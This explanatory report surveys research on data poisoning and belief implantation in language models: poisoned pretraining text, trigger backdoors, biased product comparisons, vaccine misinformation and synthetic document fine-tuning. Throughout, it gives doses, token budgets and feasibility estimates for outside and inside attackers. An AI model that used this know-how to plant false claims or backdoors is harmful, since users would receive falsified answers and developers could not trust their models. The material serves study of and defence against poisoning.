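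To see why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography, the classifier couldn't find the employer until just before the text named it, because the model had learned to predict the employer from all the text before it, including the birth date and university, rather than from the name alone. With five varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier could read nearly every detail as soon as the name was complete.

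Someone who plants the same press release a thousand times could therefore end up with a model that can finish the press release but doesn't use its claim in answers. Rewording the release takes little computing power, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that small language models are good enough to do it. Rewording also gets the claim past deduplication.

The 9.7% is probably too low for a model trained on the web. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into pretraining instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6% with only one biography each. Adding varied biographies for some people also helped the model answer questions about people with only one. Real corpora contain many questions and answers and often describe the same person in several ways, so a model may need fewer rewordings of a planted claim than these experiments suggest.

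### Claims too rare to learn

Over-weighting can also fail because it is too weak. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text in varying proportions. A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the mix. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model's accuracy was still close to zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

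They explain this as competition for limited space in the model. Suppose the average penalty on web text falls with the model's capacity M as

$$L(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

where C, A and α are constants. Using one more unit of capacity for web text lowers the penalty by αAM^(−α−1). Using it for a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the penalty by roughly f. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if

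$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Below that frequency, an ideal learner would not store the fact and would use the capacity for general language. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.283. In a direct test on biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the exponent was 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

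The proportions in these experiments are large because there are so many facts. The 320,000 biographies made up 30% of the text, so each accounted for only about one millionth of it. If the threshold falls at the measured rate as models grow from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the share needed per biography drops by another factor of 200. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, that share would be a few hundred short passages. Gu and colleagues did not measure this figure. It is a rough extrapolation from a single synthetic setting, but it is within roughly a factor of ten of the estimate from fading.

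Concentrating training text on fewer facts works better than spreading it over many. When Gu and colleagues removed half of 1.28 million biographies but kept the proportion of biographies in the training mix the same, a 410-million-parameter model went from learning almost none to answering 37% of questions about the full set. They also added compressed entries, containing just a name, birth date and occupation, during continued pretraining on real Wikipedia biographies. Adding entries equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned, and adding 30% raised it twentyfold.

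In the earlier example of a local official with 20 true mentions and 100 false ones, the counting formula gives a false share of 83%, but a small model may learn neither version and guess. A larger model is more likely to learn the false version. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, they found that larger models had generally learned facts about less popular subjects. A model that can learn facts from few mentions is also easier to influence with a small number of false ones.

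### True and false versions in competition

Unlike the experiments above, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested false claims that contradicted facts the models had already learned. The researchers used four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible falsehood, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold. They wrote both versions as news, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries, academic prose and social media captions. Then they continued pretraining the models on this text alone, with false versions making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of it.

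They sorted the models' answers into correct, false and ambiguous, where an ambiguous answer matched neither version. Typically, 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous at every ratio. The last column below excludes these answers, and its ranges are approximate because they combine the extremes of the reported figures.

| False share of the new text | False answers, out of all answers | False answers, out of those matching either version |
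|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 36–51% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 73–98% |

Churina and colleagues state in their abstract that ratios of 50% to 100% flipped over 55% of answers, but their detailed results reach that level only at ratios of 90% and above. Even so, the models switched from correct answers to false ones without becoming noticeably less decisive.

The last column is surprisingly close to the counting formula, which predicts 10%, 50% and 90–100%. Some of the agreement may be luck. If every fact had behaved identically and the models had always given the more likely answer, almost no answers would have been false at 10% and almost all would have been false at 90%. The facts varied a great deal, which makes the average change more gradually. At an even split, the true version had a small lead at most. What the models already knew is a more likely explanation for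 that lead than the advantage Krestnikov found for correct answers, which probably isn't the reason because the errors here were consistent.

The formula fits only if it excludes what the models learned before the new training. That training ran for about 12,000 updates on four passages each, or roughly 900 passages per fact. If pretraining had included 10,000 true mentions of a fact, 900 false ones would make up only 8% of all mentions. But false answers became the majority in the experiment, so recent text must count for far more than old text. This is consistent with the fading that Chang and colleagues measured.

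A model often kept its preference through a long stretch of training, then switched suddenly between one saved copy and the next. When the training text was all false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 updates. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, although their stated batch size implies about a million. They interpret the jumps as a threshold at which the false version takes over. The measurement could explain part of the suddenness, since they counted an answer as flipped once the false version became more likely than the true one, so even a steady drift would look like a jump.

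### Where the change happens

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can translate the state after each layer into a provisional next word. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, Churina and colleagues found that the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. When asked for the fastest animal, the altered model still ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" until about layer 26, then reversed sharply. A few facts reversed much earlier, and the choice between a zebra and an okapi did so as early as layer 9.

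The next experiment used patching, which copies the internal state of an unaltered model into the altered one at a chosen layer and lets the computation continue. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, with the best results in the late layers. Patching helped less when the model's preference for the falsehood was stronger.

A late-layer state from the unaltered model already carries much of the right answer, so inserting it into the altered model partly supplies the fact from outside. The result therefore doesn't prove that the true fact survived intact in the altered model. The method also requires a copy of the unaltered model, and anyone who has one could use it instead.

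The falsehoods carried over only partly to Russian. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of their answers were ambiguous, whereas in English they settled on the false answer. Someone who over-weights a claim in English can therefore make a model's Russian answers worse without getting it to repeat the claim in Russian.

### The price of heavy repetition

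Training on so few facts severely lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday scene. Scores fell much less in a control run without false claims, so the false claims seem to have caused some of the drop. Scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness stayed mostly stable, so a developer checking only those could miss the damage.

The models' explanations deteriorated in stages. After 300 updates, the 7B model still wrote fluently but explained, wrongly, that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Beyond 1,000 updates, models kept giving the false answers but could no longer justify them. One repeated the equation 5 × 6 = 25 ten times. Another, asked to explain why Marseille was the capital of France, produced a request for advice on where to stay there. An attacker would want to stop training well before this point,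 while the model gives the false answer and its prose still looks normal.

Mixing in general text reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of biographies to 30% lowered a 410-million-parameter model's average score on general tasks by 2.1 percentage points, and the model still learned almost none of the biographies. That drop came from trying to teach the model over a million facts at once. Someone who wants to change one fact can repeat it in many wordings within a tiny fraction of the data, and neither group's results suggest that this would noticeably lower general scores.

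### Whether famous facts resist

The counting formula predicts that famous facts are hard to overturn. This prediction is reasonable for an outsider whose pages are scattered through a full pretraining run, but poor when someone controls the last text a model trains on. Churina and colleagues report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones. They don't establish why, and outside researchers can't count how often each fact appeared in Qwen's training data without access to it.

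The test was unusually favourable to the falsehoods, since the models saw no general text that might have reinforced the true answers. An ordinary update on fresh web pages would include many more mentions of Paris as the capital of France, which would work against the planted claim, but it might include none of a deputy mayor's birthplace. An employee who slips a false claim into such an update would therefore find it much easier to change the model's answer about the deputy mayor than about Paris, even if a model trained only on falsehoods will get both wrong.

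## Planting a false claim in pretraining data

Churina and colleagues' models learned falsehoods from training text that contained little else. But an outsider's false pages make up a tiny part of a huge body of ordinary text, and the developer then puts the model through post-training. Several research groups have trained models from scratch under roughly these conditions. Planted text did bias the finished models, but how much an attacker needs depends heavily on what else the corpus contains about the false claim.

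### Rival printers and the size of Texas

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted text. They drew up 50 comparisons between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They chose which product to favour at random, and in the factual comparisons they always favoured the wrong answer.

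Zhang and colleagues tested an attack they call belief manipulation, where *belief* need only mean a consistent tendency to answer as if a claim were true. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, with answers favouring each side. The researchers added 40 of the questions to the training data as short dialogues with the biased answer and kept the other 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the biased answer a higher probability than the opposing one. The questions contained no special phrase, so the bias could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

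The researchers then trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, using public datasets that the imagined attacker had no control over. After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The researchers found no clear relationship between model size and the size of this increase. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the poisoned 7B model answered that Texas is slightly smaller, giving areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Both figures are wrong, and Texas is over 60% larger.

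The 100 comparisons shared 100 million planted tokens, or about a million each. If a question and its short answer took up 50 tokens, each of the 40 training dialogues for a comparison appeared about 500 times. Honest comparisons of HP's printers with Epson's probably appear far less often than that in 100 billion tokens, so the planted answers must have made up most of the training text on most of these questions.

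Using comparisons does avoid one flaw in tests of this kind. Krestnikov points out that testing one true answer against one false answer favours the truth when there are many possible errors. Suppose half the training text gives the right answer and the other half is split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies assigns 50% probability to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the right answer scores higher than any wrong one even though half the text was wrong. Two printers can be put in only two orders, so there is only one wrong answer and the problem doesn't arise.

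Zhang and colleagues also planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, to make the model comply with harmful requests. Ordinary safety training overwrote it. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although their answers often became incoherent. A likely reason for the difference is that safety training deals directly with harmful requests, while a general set of example answers contains little or nothing about the merits of Epson printers. If so, a planted claim survives post-training mainly because no one has included examples that correct it.

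### Smaller doses

Zhang and colleagues' abstract also mentions a much lower threshold, 0.001% of the training data, but that applies only to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. They chose this attack because it was their most potent, and trained models with the planted share of the data ranging from 0.1% down to 0.0001%. The backdoor was clearly effective at 0.001% and above, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. They didn't repeat this series of tests for false claims.

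Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested lower doses of biased comparisons in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They used three of the same product pairs, including Boeing and Airbus, and trained a separate set of models on each. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and about 40 tokens of training text per parameter. Planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Each model's planted text covered only one comparison, so even the low percentages could amount to a lot of text about it.

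| Models | Training tokens | Planted share | Planted tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all sizes | 100 billion | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| Graf and colleagues, 65M | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million |
| Graf and colleagues, 65M | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | 26,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3B | 52 billion | 0.1% | 52 million |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3B | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 |

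The planted text clearly shifted the models' preferences, both before and after further training on ordinary chat and safety examples. But the larger models lost more of the bias in that further training. The 65M model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709M model kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues saw no such trend in their larger models, which also went through a second stage of post-training. The two results are compatible, since Zhang and colleagues counted the bias as surviving if a model differed measurably from a clean one. It remains unclear how much of the bias would remain in a commercial model many times larger than any of these.

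Graf and colleagues scored the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in which company's name came first. A model that had learned only to name Boeing before Airbus might therefore have looked biased towards Boeing.

### 250 documents and an unused phrase

The best-known result in this field comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 planted documents were enough to install a gibberish backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the study.

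The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text at random and trained three models for every combination of model size and document count. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. Since 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600M model but only 0.00016% for the 13B model, the backdoor's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data.

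Souly and colleagues also tested how planted behaviour fades, using a different backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run the decline was approximately logarithmic, like the forgetting of new facts that Chang and colleagues measured. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted text into the data, but they had too few cases to work out a rule.

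Training aimed at the behaviour itself worked much faster. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the trigger almost stopped working. They describe this as simulated alignment, and they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

Changing a known fact would probably take more than 250 documents. The trigger was a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so adding clean text gives the model almost no examples of anything else following it. The planted documents only have to be numerous enough for the model to learn the pattern. A fact like the capital of France has true mentions throughout the corpus, and a larger corpus contains more of them for the planted documents to counteract.

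The counting formula makes the difference plain. Suppose true mentions of a fact occur at a rate r per token in a corpus of N tokens, so that there are rN of them. If nobody deletes or re-weights anything, the number of false mentions F needed to reach a false share s is

$$F = \frac{s}{1-s}\, rN$$

which grows in proportion to the corpus. For the trigger, r is practically zero, so the required number doesn't grow. The table applies the formula to 250 false documents in corpora the size of those used for the 600M and 13B models.

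| Target | True mentions, 12 billion tokens | False share | True mentions, 260 billion tokens | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused trigger phrase | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Local fact with 20 pages in all | 20 | 93% | 20 | 93% |
| Fact stated once per 10 million tokens | 1,200 | 17% | 26,000 | 1% |

These are predictions, not measurements. Graf and colleagues provide some support for them. When the planted share stayed the same, their models showed a fairly stable bias before fine-tuning, even though the largest model saw 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. If only the number of planted tokens mattered, the bias should have grown. But a model that already preferred the planted side on nearly every question would have had no room to become more biased.

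A better experiment would be to pretrain models with a fixed number of false documents and vary the number of true ones. Nobody seems to have published one like this. Churina and colleagues come closest, but they varied the ratio of false to true text in models that had already finished pretraining.

Planting a false claim about something almost nobody has written about is much more like planting the trigger than like changing the model's answer about the capital of France. For a new product or a deputy mayor, a few hundred documents might be enough, roughly as the measurements by Gu and colleagues suggested. But a false claim is harder to learn than gibberish, because the model has to connect it with many different questions. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

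### Medical misinformation among millions of true references

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a heavily documented subject, medicine, in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. The team, led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, altered The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, The Pile contained over 14 million references to the medical topics the team chose, and about 4.5% of its documents mentioned them. The team had GPT-3.5 write false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text on one of three topics. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

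The researchers then tried much smaller amounts. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, adds that the prompts were adversarial and that the model's scores on standard language tests didn't change. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information with this amount of misinformation.

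It isn't clear from these accounts how the two percentages are related. If the 4.8% is a relative increase and both figures describe the same answers, an unaltered model would have been wrong almost as often. If it is an increase in percentage points, the planted articles caused most of the errors.

Even so, 2,000 articles had a measurable effect on a subject with an enormous number of honest documents, which seems to contradict the counting formula. The likely explanation is that true text about vaccines doesn't compete with every false statement about them, since an article can make a dozen specific false claims that honest pages mostly may never mention. The researchers also counted any harmful answer, not just one chosen beforehand. Making a model less reliable on vaccines should therefore be easier than making it give one particular wrong answer to a question that thousands of pages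 answer correctly.

### Beyond the direct question

A model that prefers a false answer when asked directly may not use it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight finished models on 1,000 statements per country naming the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. Control models were trained on the same number of statements naming the right capital. The researchers then asked direct questions and, much as Zhang and colleagues had, compared the probabilities of the true and planted answers. The models trained on false statements preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

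They also used each model in a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program chose the card that best fitted the answers. It picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models.

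The false training did more general damage, lowering the program's accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. This was partly because some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, and such a mixture can point to a third city. Someone who plants a claim may therefore make a model's advice worse without getting the result they wanted.

Scoring by probability can also miss some of the bias. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found written answers that asserted the planted falsehood even though the true answer scored higher. They found no cases of the reverse.

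Their other experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

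The models' answers often left out the number 183 but repeated the story about arson, so a check for the false number alone would have missed many of them. The three training runs varied widely, giving 2, 5 and 8 false answers out of 12. The posts were also concentrated late in training, where they made up 1.76% of the text, which is closer to what an employee could arrange than to what an outsider could.

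### A billion tokens in every trillion

A share of 0.1% means a billion tokens in every trillion, or 5.9 billion for a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's. Writing that much text is now much easier than getting it into a developer's dataset. Futurism reports that Alber's team generated 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. At about 500 tokens each, the average for their vaccine articles, that is 75 million tokens a day, so 5.9 billion would take 79 days.

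Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% is realistic because they estimate that an attacker could reach 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone. They base this on work by Carlini and colleagues, which estimates that 6.5% of Wikipedia is open to edits that would still be online when Wikipedia saves one of its periodic copies. The calculation assumes that the attacker's text fills all of that 6.5% and that the developer doesn't notice. Nobody has altered that much of Wikipedia, and one person attempting it would probably attract attention long before finishing.

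The 4.3% share of the OLMo data that Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wikipedia also looks too high. They describe their 100 billion tokens as about 5% of the full dataset, which implies a total of 2 trillion tokens, with 86 billion from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia contains roughly 5 billion words, so the developers would have had to repeat it more than ten times. If they used it once, it would supply about 0.3% of the data, and 6.5% of that is 0.02% of the whole. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. That figure measures documents rather than tokens, but it also suggests that Wikipedia alone can't provide 0.1%.

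Graf and colleagues also simulated what would happen to text that outsiders add to other people's pages across the rest of the web, without posting anything. They estimated that an attempt on a typical crawled page would get the text into the final training data 0.13% of the time. The added passages averaged fewer than 40 words, or about 50 tokens. At that length and success rate, planting a billion tokens would take attempts on roughly 15 billion pages.

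On these figures, one outsider could not supply 0.1% of a large pretraining corpus. Changing one obscure fact takes far less text. The million tokens that Zhang and colleagues devoted to each comparison would be less than 0.00002% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and a few hundred short documents would be an even smaller share. Anthropic believes attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, not by how many documents they could write.

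An employee who can add files to the dataset doesn't have that problem. In Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, as much as Zhang and colleagues planted for all 100 of their comparisons. A language model could write that much text in less than a day and a half at the rate Alber's team generated theirs.

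## Fine-tuning a finished model on documents that assert a false fact

Someone who fine-tunes a finished model chooses all the text in its last stage of training, so less of that text contradicts a false claim than in pretraining. The best-studied method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere developed it for safety work, such as testing how a model behaves when it has false information about its own situation, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can use it to change the model's facts.

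### Building a world around the claim

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught several models that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). They first described a world where this is true, including background, reasons and consequences. A language model condensed the description into key facts. For each fact, it listed the kinds of document that might mention it, planned specific documents of each kind, and wrote several versions of each. It then criticised and rewrote them to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]". The researchers trained the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, using the same method as in pretraining.

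The documents have to agree with each other, but they don't have to be realistic. Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a large difference. They then found that a bug had kept the full description from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted the claim. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took a set of poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Consistency and plain statements of the claim helped a lot, while realism helped much less.

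It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Style did matter in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their models saw conflicting versions of each biography, while every document here supports the same claim.

Varied documents help the model apply the claim, much as varied biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model use the claim far more in related reasoning.

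The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted the claims about as well as training without the notice, except for the most implausible claims.

### How many documents, and which claims fail

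Wang and colleagues tested twelve false claims in three groups. Four were about events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion American AI project in place of the real $500 billion one. Four were about earlier events, such as a judge upholding Elon Musk's Tesla pay package when she had struck it down. The last four contradicted basic knowledge, including the cake claim, a new dwarf planet, and a claim that sums give different results in different places.

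After training on 40,000 documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to give the false answer to direct questions in all three groups. In the hardest test, the model had to pick the more likely of two descriptions, one of the true world and one of the false. Scores on this test fell steadily from the most plausible group to the least. The clearest failure was the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem but chose the square law when given both descriptions.

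Larger models don't seem to resist false facts any better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning instilled the implausible claims about equally well in three Claude models of increasing ability. Slocum and colleagues tested six claims on open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models gave the false answer at least as often as the smaller ones. The largest models in these experiments are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026, so the trend may not continue.

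To find how many documents were needed, the researchers trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. The false answers typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. That is similar to the roughly one million tokens per comparison that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining. For implausible claims, training on more text kept strengthening the effect.

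Plausible claims also needed fewer different documents, as long as the model saw each one more often. Repetition worked less well for an implausible claim, that human reviewers always ignore code beneath a certain comment. When the researchers reused 2,000 documents instead of writing 40,000, with the same amount of training, the rate of false answers to open questions about this claim fell from 80% to 50%.

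Before spending any money, a person could predict much of the variation in how well fine-tuning implants different false claims. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that unaltered models gave to the false option in two-way questions. Across 24 claims, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests.

### Three tests of belief depth

To find out whether models do more than repeat a claim, Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (*generality*), keeps to it when challenged (*robustness*), and represents it internally the way it represents true claims (*internal representation*). Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with one claim implanted at a time.

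The researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning with two methods that require fewer resources. The first was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each claim and the researchers kept the most effective one.

The second was *direct weight editing*, which changes a stored association without training on documents. Parts of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, in which the internal state for a subject retrieves an associated object. The editing program calculates a weight change that makes the same subject retrieve a different object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers used a recent version called AlphaEdit and split each invented world into many one-sentence edits.

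The tests of generality used tasks that never stated the claim. They included questions about the claim's consequences, rough estimates of a quantity it would affect, and practical work such as writing code for a smart oven. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompted and fine-tuned models regularly used the false claims, while edited models mostly didn't. The prompted and fine-tuned models did so less often when a claim contradicted basic knowledge.

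In one invented world, financial traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether finance students should study neuroscience, the fine-tuned model recommended it and cited brain scans and a hedge fund from the invented description. Churina and colleagues' models lost the ability to justify their false answers after long training, but the documents here supply justifications along with the false claim.

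Direct editing failed partly because each claim was a story rather than a single association. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing details makes the internal state that the program has to find less distinct. Making more edits per claim didn't reliably help. Editing might work better than this comparison suggests for someone who only wants a model to name a different capital city.

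The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The fine-tuned models then gave only slightly fewer false answers, while the prompted models gave substantially fewer. In another test, a second model argued against the false claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave way. The fine-tuned models usually kept to the claim, often producing counter-arguments from the invented world, and abandoned only some of the least plausible claims.

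Slocum and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B up to 1,200 tokens to think critically before answering, but the rate of false answers hardly changed. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that developers haven't trained models to question what they have learned, so future models may do better.

**Internal representation.** A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal state. A probe trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so both for fine-tuned models and for models that were only given the claims in a prompt. The prompted models stopped asserting the claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change.

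In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one 8-billion-parameter model. They added 20 claims they hadn't implanted to the test set, then trained probes on 59 of the 60 claims to classify the one left out. If a probe can identify the false claims, the model still represents them differently from real knowledge.

| Type of claim | Example | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Harder probe |
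|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cut-off | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Yes | Yes | Missed all |
| Event before the cut-off | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Yes | Yes | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly | Found |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Found |

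The synthetic documents used far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Its ability to distinguish a claim therefore doesn't prove that the model still treats the claim as false.

The results for recent events are also weaker than they look. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the unaltered model already found the false versions more plausible. It also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, while the fine-tuned model declined a fifth, and the scores exclude those refusals.

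### The cake claim under questioning

A model trained on the cake documents gives 450°F when a user asks for the right oven temperature. Someone who bakes might notice the mistake.

The error is harder to spot when the question doesn't mention temperature. Slocum and colleagues asked the altered model to estimate bakeries' budget for maintaining equipment. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, and the model based its estimate on ovens running at 450°F. A user who saw only the final figure would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

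When the researchers prompted Qwen3-32B to examine the reliability of its own knowledge, it produced nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning included the fact that 350°F is common advice, but the final answer was still 450°F.

Supplying the correct information works better, but only partly. Wang and colleagues put a full description of the true facts into the prompt for a range of claims. The models then switched to the true answer in questions with two options, but their open-ended answers changed much less. A product that retrieves a reliable baking guide might therefore still give some wrong advice.

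### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

Training a model on the claim that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024 might also make it treat a probable consequence as more likely, such as schools updating their science lessons. A separate experiment tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using three of Wang and colleagues' implausible claims. For each claim, a truth probe scored, from 0 (false) to 1 (true), 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, 20 with the opposite meaning and 20 unrelated ones. The table shows the average change after training.

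| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Statements it makes likelier | Opposite statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Sums depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Sums depend on location | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

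In the 3B model, fine-tuning on each of the three claims raised the scores of statements that would follow from it. In the 8B model, only the claim about sums clearly had this effect. The 3B model's scores also shifted on unrelated statements, so the wider spread may partly reflect a general disturbance. The probe is also rough, since it gave the invented dwarf planet a score of 0.94 in the 3B model before any fine-tuning.

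The gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements also narrowed in the 8B model, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The falsehoods may not be the cause, because a change of subject can have a similar effect. Training on mathematics, with no false claims added, narrowed the gap to 0.75, though training on ordinary dialogue did not change it.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents asserting a single false claim, and asked them whether various names were real or fictional. The fine-tuned models became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

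Fine-tuning on documents has had less effect on models' opinions than on their beliefs about specific facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the model's sentiment when questions were directly about these subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. Slocum and colleagues' tasks may explain the difference, because code for an oven has to contain a temperature and the model can insert the false one, whereas a claim about overdiagnosis doesn't determine how a model should do most tasks.

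The same researchers also fine-tuned models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. The resulting shifts in the models' views were weaker on questions further from the training topics, but the fine-tuning also affected results on a separate test of gender bias. Someone who wants to give a model a general slant may do better with example conversations than with documents.

### Imitation or belief

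Critics of the method doubt that tests like these can distinguish belief from pretending. In one replication, Llama 3.3 70B trained on 10,000 documents about honey spoiling scored between 48% and 78% on Wang and colleagues' four measures. An unaltered copy told to pretend that honey spoils scored 100% on all four. It stayed at or near 100% even when the prompt also warned that the model had learned something false, or supplied the true account.

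Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction and got a different result. The model they told to pretend did well on simple questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers, while fine-tuned models withstood that scrutiny. The difference could come from the wording of the instructions or the choice of claims.

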